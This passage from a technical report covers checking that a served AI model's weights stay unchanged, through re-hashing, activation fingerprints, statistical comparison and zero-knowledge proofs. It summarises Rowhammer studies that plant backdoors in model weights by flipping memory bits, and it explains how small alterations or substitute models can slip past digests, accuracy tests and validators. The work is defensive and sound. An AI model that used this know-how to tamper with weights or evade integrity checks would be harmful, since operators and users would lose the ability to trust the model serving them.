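| Naskar | Nothing | The chip, for secrecy only |

Naskar sketches a remedy that would attach an authentication tag to every 64-byte piece of the weights and build a tree over the tags, with only its root inside the chip. With 16-byte tags, a 17.5 GB slice would need about 4.4 GB of them, far too much for on-chip memory, so the tree is necessary. The accelerator would check each piece as it read it, and a failed check would stop the fetch before the altered weights reached the calculation. If the chip also signed the root together with a verifier's nonce, its report would identify the weights that pass through this unit. The engine could still make the accelerator read a second model from ordinary memory, unless the hardware accepted weights only by this route.

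## Changes after loading and checks while the model serves

A digest of the weights in GPU memory describes them only at the moment it was computed. The engine may then serve the same model for weeks, and the weights can change at any time, on purpose or by accident. Evidence that the weights stayed unchanged therefore has to cover the whole serving period, and a checker needs to know which changes to expect.

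### Changes that operators make on purpose

Reinforcement learning changes resident weights frequently. A model answers a set of problems, a scoring program rewards the good answers, and a training program uses the rewards to adjust the weights. The engines that produce the answers must then load the adjusted weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, with answers generated on GPUs supplied by contributors around the world. At 2 bytes per parameter, each new version is 64 GB, and most of its numbers may differ slightly from those in the previous version. A checker who kept comparing the GPUs' weights with the first version's digest would report a mismatch after every update.

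Loading an adapter leaves the base model's digest unchanged, but the adapter needs its own digest. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a deployment may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates while it runs. They say current attestation systems can't cover such a combination and still let a checker verify each component efficiently.

Operators also offload weights, moving them out of GPU memory to make room for something else and later copying them back from main memory or the weight files. The reloaded weights should match the original digest. They can differ, though, if something altered the copy in main memory or if the engine reads the files again without checking them, so a digest from the first load doesn't verify the reloaded weights.

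| Event | Expected effect on the digest | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Update during reinforcement learning | Changes to the new version's value | A reference value for each version |
| Adapter loaded | Base digest stays the same | A reference value for each permitted adapter |
| Weights offloaded and reloaded | Stays the same | A new measurement after each reload |
| Memory fault or tampering | Changes without a recorded update | A complete record of approved updates |

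A digest alone can't distinguish an update from tampering, because both change the weights. Before the engine loads an update, the developer or operator can sign a record of it that contains a version number and the new reference digest. The checker then accepts a changed digest only if it matches the latest record, so an engine that returns to an old version fails the check even though that version was once approved. If the engine replaces tensors one at a time, its weights are briefly a mixture of two versions and match neither record, so it should stop answering requests until the update is complete.

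Weights that change often must also be hashed often. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a typical production deployment may have to verify dozens of model variants a day. A Merkle tree reduces the hashing when fine-tuning changes only a few layers, but it saves little after a reinforcement learning step that adjusts nearly every weight.

### A memory fault in weights that a processor and GPU share

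Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Accessing one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can use Rowhammer to alter data it has no permission to write.

Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, altered a model's weights this way on a desktop processor, the Intel Core i7-8700, whose integrated GPU shares 8 GB of main memory with it. OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, let the GPU read the weights where the processor had loaded them, without copying them. The bits flipped after OpenVINO had tied the model to these weights and before the first inference, so every later answer came from the altered model. The weight file on disk did not change, and a digest computed before loading would have matched its reference value.

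The attack was meant to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern. Wang and colleagues tested three models that sort photographs into ten categories, each with 8-bit and 32-bit weights.

| Model and weight format | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
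| VGG-16, 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

On average, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of the images with the pattern, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 86.3%. An operator who tracked accuracy would probably notice the 11-point drop in the 32-bit ResNet-50, but the half-point drop in the 8-bit VGG-16 would be hard to tell from chance. The attack changed very little of each model. In the 32-bit ResNet-50, for example, it flipped 1,701 of about 776 million bits (97 MB), or about two in a million.

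The attacker in this experiment could already run a program on the same machine, had studied its memory chips beforehand, and could pause the victim's program at chosen moments. On Linux, pausing another program normally requires the same user account or administrator rights, and an administrator could overwrite the weights without Rowhammer. The result is therefore most relevant to machines that run untrusted programs alongside the model. Wang and colleagues tested only one machine, and their largest model is less than a thousandth the size of the 140 GB example.

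### Bit flips on GPUs with their own memory

The GPUs in the running example have their own memory, and a program on the processor can't disturb rows in chips it can't access. It would have to corrupt the weights in main memory before the engine copied them to the GPU, which gives it much less time. Corrupting the encrypted copy in a bounce buffer wouldn't work, since the authentication tag would no longer match. Any part of the model that the engine leaves in main memory stays exposed for as long as the model runs.

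*GPUHammer* (2025) reported that a program running on a GPU could flip bits in its memory through Rowhammer, the first such result for a separate NVIDIA GPU. The GPU was an RTX A6000, a workstation model with GDDR6 memory, and the experiment assumed that two users took turns on it and that error correction was off. Wang and colleagues overlook such programs when they conclude that a model in a separate GPU's memory keeps its integrity during inference because no attacker on the CPU can reach it.

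That study tested the eight flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. It made 50 attempts on each classifier, moving the weights every time so that the flip hit a different weight. The most damaging attempt reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02% with one flipped bit.

The damage depended on which bit flipped. Two of the four flips tested hit the highest bit of the exponent, which sets a floating-point number's scale. Changing this bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a 16-bit weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The other two flips hit the fraction part and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The damage to the 32-bit models was small because none of the flips hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

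Later attacks found many more vulnerable bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same University of Toronto group, compares its results with four earlier ones. All the figures are for GPUs with error correction off, and *GPUThor*'s own are extrapolated from four memory banks (sections of a memory chip) on each GPU.

| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 |
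| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

An attacker can also corrupt the page tables that kernels use to find the weights, rather than the weights themselves. According to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team, GPUBreach gained read and write access to all GPU memory by doing this. In one demonstration, a model's accuracy fell silently from 80% to 0%.

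ThaiCERT mentions cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, as a way to manipulate models. If an attacker alters the library's code or makes the kernels read from different addresses, a digest of the original weights still matches, but the fifth premise, that the kernels read these weights and no others, is false.

### Whether error correction or confidential mode prevents the flips

GPU error correction stores extra bits that let the memory system repair small errors. On the workstation GPUs that Lin and colleagues studied, one extra byte appears to protect each 16-byte block, which can hold eight 16-bit weights. The GPU can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. If three or more bits flip, it may change the block to a wrong value without reporting an error.

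Error correction was enough to stop the earlier attacks, whose bit flips were too sparse to put two in one block. *GPUHammer* estimated that it takes up 6.5% of memory and slows machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. However, with error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three across their four GPUs.

The researchers then turned error correction on for the A6000 and recorded 94 errors that the GPU could detect but not correct, about one per hour of the attack, and one silent wrong correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack fully took over the host on all four GPUs with error correction on, but the paper supports this only for the A6000. The other three GPUs were in cloud machines whose provider didn't offer the setting.

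For weights in GPU memory, an error that the GPU detects is less dangerous than a silent one. On these GPUs, a detected error stops every running program and forces a reset, so the operator has to load the weights again. But Lin and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds between detection and the end of the program, and the kernel used the corrupted data in that time. After a silent wrong correction, the altered weight stays in memory and the operator sees no error.

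NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, reports that NVIDIA advises using error correction together with the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. OSG adds that neither error correction alone nor a driver update fully solves the problem. The IOMMU protects the host from a compromised GPU, but it doesn't protect the weights in GPU memory.

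Operators can also monitor the errors that the GPU reports. A sudden rise in corrected errors may indicate an attack or a failing chip. But the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, according to Lin and colleagues, and silent errors don't cause the GPU to replace faulty rows.

Confidential mode blocks the attack in *GPUHammer* by giving the whole GPU to one confidential VM, so another customer's program can't run on the GPU and disturb rows next to the weights. It doesn't make the memory itself more resistant, and a hostile program inside the VM would still share the GPU with the model. No published bit flip comes from a GPU in confidential mode, but the four GPUs with published flips belong to the Ampere generation, which predates the mode.

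The H100 in the running example uses a different type of memory, HBM, which has error correction built into its chips. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the HBM GPUs they tested, and *GPUHammer* reported none on the A100. These results are weak evidence of immunity, because built-in correction can hide single flips from researchers, and three flips in one block could still produce a wrong correction. On the A6000, the number of known flips per gigabyte rose from 16 to 114,488 in about a year because researchers found better methods. For H100s in confidential mode, software inside the VM is still the greater concern, because it can overwrite weights directly.

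### What repeated hashing can show

Re-hashing means computing the digest of the resident weights again at intervals while the model serves. Suppose a check starts every T seconds and takes h seconds. If a byte changes just after the program reads it, the next check will read it T seconds later and finish at most h seconds after that. A lasting change therefore goes unnoticed for at most T + h seconds, and for (T + h)/2 seconds on average.

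With a check every 10 minutes, altered weights could produce answers for about 10 minutes. A server that generates 2,000 tokens per second would write 1.2 million tokens in that time. After a mismatch, the operator has to treat every answer since the start of the last successful check as suspect, because a change during that check could have altered bytes the check had already read.

Someone could alter the weights after one check and restore them before the next, and the two digests would still match. This is easy if the checks follow a fixed schedule. Random timing makes it riskier. With one quick check at a random time every 10 minutes on average, an alteration that lasts 30 seconds has about a 5% chance of overlapping with a check. The chance that 24 such alterations all escape detection is about 30%.

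The speed of the hash limits how often an operator can check the weights. Wang and colleagues' defence against their own attack computes a SHA-256 digest of the weights in shared memory immediately before inference and cancels the request if the digest doesn't match. The check took 111 milliseconds for the 14.3 MiB of weights in the 8-bit VGG-16 and 206 milliseconds for the 24.3 MiB in the 8-bit ResNet-50. At the ResNet-50 rate, about 124 MB per second, hashing 140 GB would take about 19 minutes. Newer processors with SHA-256 instructions are faster, but a check on the processor would first have to copy the weights back from a separate GPU.

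Hashing on the GPU avoids the copy. Hashing a 17.5 GB slice takes an estimated 0.2 seconds, so a check every minute would use about 0.3% of each GPU's time.

Wang and colleagues run their check once per deployment, so it catches bits that flipped before the check but misses any that flip later, including between the check and the start of inference. As with any digest computed on the GPU, the CPU's attestation report must also cover the hashing program.

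A digest mismatch doesn't show what caused it. Separate digests for each layer would show which layer changed, and the operator could compare that layer with the weight file to find the altered bits. A few scattered flips suggest a memory fault, while a whole layer of different numbers suggests a bad update or deliberate replacement. But a Rowhammer attack also leaves scattered flips, and only their effect on the model, such as a backdoor, would suggest intent.

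### Outputs as evidence of the weights in use

Re-hashing can't detect that a model is running on a second copy of the weights, but the model's outputs can provide evidence of this because they depend on the weights that produced them, wherever those weights are in memory.

Checks are difficult mainly because correct weights don't always produce exactly the same numbers. A GPU rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In the 16-bit format FP16, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, since the format can't represent 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice leaves 2,048, while adding the two ones first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. The order can vary with the type of GPU, the number of requests it processes together and the way the engine splits the model. A checker therefore has to accept small differences, and any alteration whose effect is within that tolerance will pass.

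A rough calculation shows how much the effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. If each output of a matrix is a sum of 8,192 products, and the weights are of similar size with random signs, the sum is about √8,192, or 90, times as large as a typical product. Flipping the lowest bit of a 16-bit weight changes one product by at most 0.1%, and the sum by about 1 part in 90,000. Rounding a number to 16 bits can change it by 1 part in 2,048, so rounding error hides the flipped bit. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies one product by 65,536, which makes it about 720 times as large as the original sum. Almost any comparison of outputs would detect this.

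| Method | What the checker needs | Numerical noise | Detects a few altered bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation on a trusted copy | The weights, the request and the answer | Needs a tolerance | If the effect exceeds the tolerance |
| Fingerprints of activations | The same, and the provider's fingerprints | The fingerprint has to absorb it | If the effect exceeds the tolerance |
| Statistical comparison | Many answers and a trusted sample | Looks like a slightly different model | Only if behaviour changes clearly |
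| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and a commitment to the weights | None inside the proof | Yes, if the prover used them |

In recomputation, a trusted checker runs the same request on its own copy of the model. The checker already has the answer's text, so it can process all of it in one pass instead of generating it again one token at a time. The provider can also send its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computed, for the checker to compare with its own. Activations reveal more than the text does, because slightly different activations can produce the same words. Sending 8,192 final-layer activations for each token, at 2 bytes each, would add 16 KB per token, so a practical system sends a short fingerprint of them instead.

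### A training run that checks both the file and the computation

INTELLECT-2 combined a digest of the weight file with activation fingerprints because Prime Intellect, the company that ran it, couldn't trust the GPUs that generated the model's training answers. Contributors could earn rewards by joining with their own machines. Without these checks, a contributor could have run a smaller or more heavily quantized model and earned the same reward for less work.

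The file check protects contributors from accidental errors. The training machines send each new checkpoint in shards through relay servers. Each contributor's machine assembles the shards, computes a SHA-256 digest of the checkpoint and compares it with the reference value that the training machines send with the weights. If the two differ, the machine discards the checkpoint and tries the next available one, because the discarded one would probably be out of date by the time it could be downloaded again. The reference value comes through the same relays as the weights, so Jaghouar and colleagues have to trust the relays, and say they do.

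A dishonest contributor could pass the file check and then run something else, so the engine also has to provide evidence about its computation. When it generates text with 16-bit weights, it uses a scheme called TOPLOC, which saves the final layer's activations and hashes them at every 32nd token. The hash is locality-sensitive, meaning that similar inputs give similar results, so it tolerates small rounding differences that would completely change an ordinary cryptographic hash. The CPU computes the hashes while the GPU continues with the next tokens, and the whole procedure slows generation by about 1%.

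A trusted validator then passes the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. This can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. Jaghouar and colleagues write that the fingerprints tolerate different GPUs and different ways of splitting the model, and that they reliably detect quantized or malicious versions. Quantization changes nearly every weight, so detecting it doesn't show how few altered bits the fingerprints would catch. By the calculation above, they should catch a flip in a high exponent bit and miss a flip in a single low bit. It is harder to predict whether they would catch a backdoor made of several hundred flips. The validator would be most likely to catch one on a request that contains the trigger.

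Fingerprints alone don't show that the correct model generated the text. A contributor could write the text with a smaller model, then run the correct model over it once to produce valid activations. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also examine how likely the correct model was to choose each token. Text sampled from the correct model gives one cluster of values near 1, and text from a smaller model adds a second cluster near 0.

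The validator accepts an answer that stops before the maximum length only if the model gave the stop token a probability above 0.1, so contributors can't save effort by cutting answers short. Each machine must also select its problems with a formula that uses its own address, the training step and the number of answers it has submitted, so it can't pick easy ones.

The validator can save more time by checking a random sample of the work. If it checks 5% of batches and a contributor cheats on 50 batches, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Since 19 out of 20 batches go unchecked, the penalty for each detected batch has to be at least 19 times what the contributor saves by cheating on one to make cheating unprofitable on average.

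Penalties don't prevent memory chips from failing, but random checks can still find the faults. If a fault lasts and affects every batch enough to exceed the tolerance, the validator will find it after 20 batches on average. A batch check also covers the text the model produced, while a digest of its weights taken a minute later does not.

Commercial services would have trouble using this arrangement. The provider has to produce fingerprints, and the validator needs the weights, which the developer of a private model may not share with outside auditors. The validator also needs the user's request and the answer. A user who encrypts requests so that only a confidential VM can read them would have to let the validator read them too, perhaps by requiring it to run in its own confidential VM.

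### Statistical comparison and zero-knowledge proofs

An outsider with no help from the provider can still compare many of its answers with answers from a trusted copy. The number of tokens needed depends on how much the two models differ. Statisticians measure the difference between two probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if they are identical. If the checker knows the probabilities that each model assigns to every token, the chance of mistaking one model for the other falls roughly as e^(−nD) after n tokens. To reduce that chance to α, the checker needs about

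n = ln(1/α) / D

tokens. For a one-in-a-million chance and D = 0.01, this is about 1,400 tokens. For D = 0.000001, it is about 14 million. The calculation also assumes that the trusted copy and an honest provider produce identical probabilities, although rounding makes them differ slightly. Once an alteration has less effect than rounding does, more tokens don't help, because the checker can't tell the altered model from the right model on another GPU.

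Checking is even harder for someone who sees only the model's text output. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 8-bit versions of four models from their text, but the classifiers did no better than guessing, even though quantization had changed nearly every weight. Such a classifier is unlikely to detect a few altered bits unless they visibly damage the model.

Accuracy tests are weak evidence that a model's weights are unchanged. If an operator tested Wang and colleagues' 8-bit VGG-16 on 1,000 ordinary images, chance alone would shift the score by about 0.9 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point drop the backdoor caused. The operator would need about 12,000 images to reduce that random error to a quarter of a point. Comparing the model's individual answers with those of a trusted copy on the same images would be more efficient.

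Zero-knowledge proofs could give outsiders much stronger evidence without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the provider to one set of weights W, as a digest would. For a request x, the provider returns the answer y with a proof that it knows weights matching the commitment and that running the model f with those weights gives f(W, x) = y. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about W. An auditor could therefore verify a private model, which recomputation doesn't allow. Spoczynski and Melara list zero-knowledge proofs of model integrity among the capabilities their combination of hashing and hardware attestation would enable.

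A provider can't feasibly produce a valid proof from weights that differ from the committed ones by even a single bit. It could still compute the proof from a correct copy while the GPU served an altered one, but this would succeed only when both copies give the same answer. Any answer that passes the check is therefore the one the committed model would have given.

Proof systems generally work with exact whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to convert the model into that form, and the converted model can give a different answer from the floating-point model on the GPU. An honest provider would have to serve answers from the converted model or allow for small differences, which would let small alterations through. Producing the proof also takes much more computation than producing the answer, so a provider might do it for only a sample of requests. The commitment also covers the converted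 weights, and an auditor needs separate evidence that they came from the developer's file.
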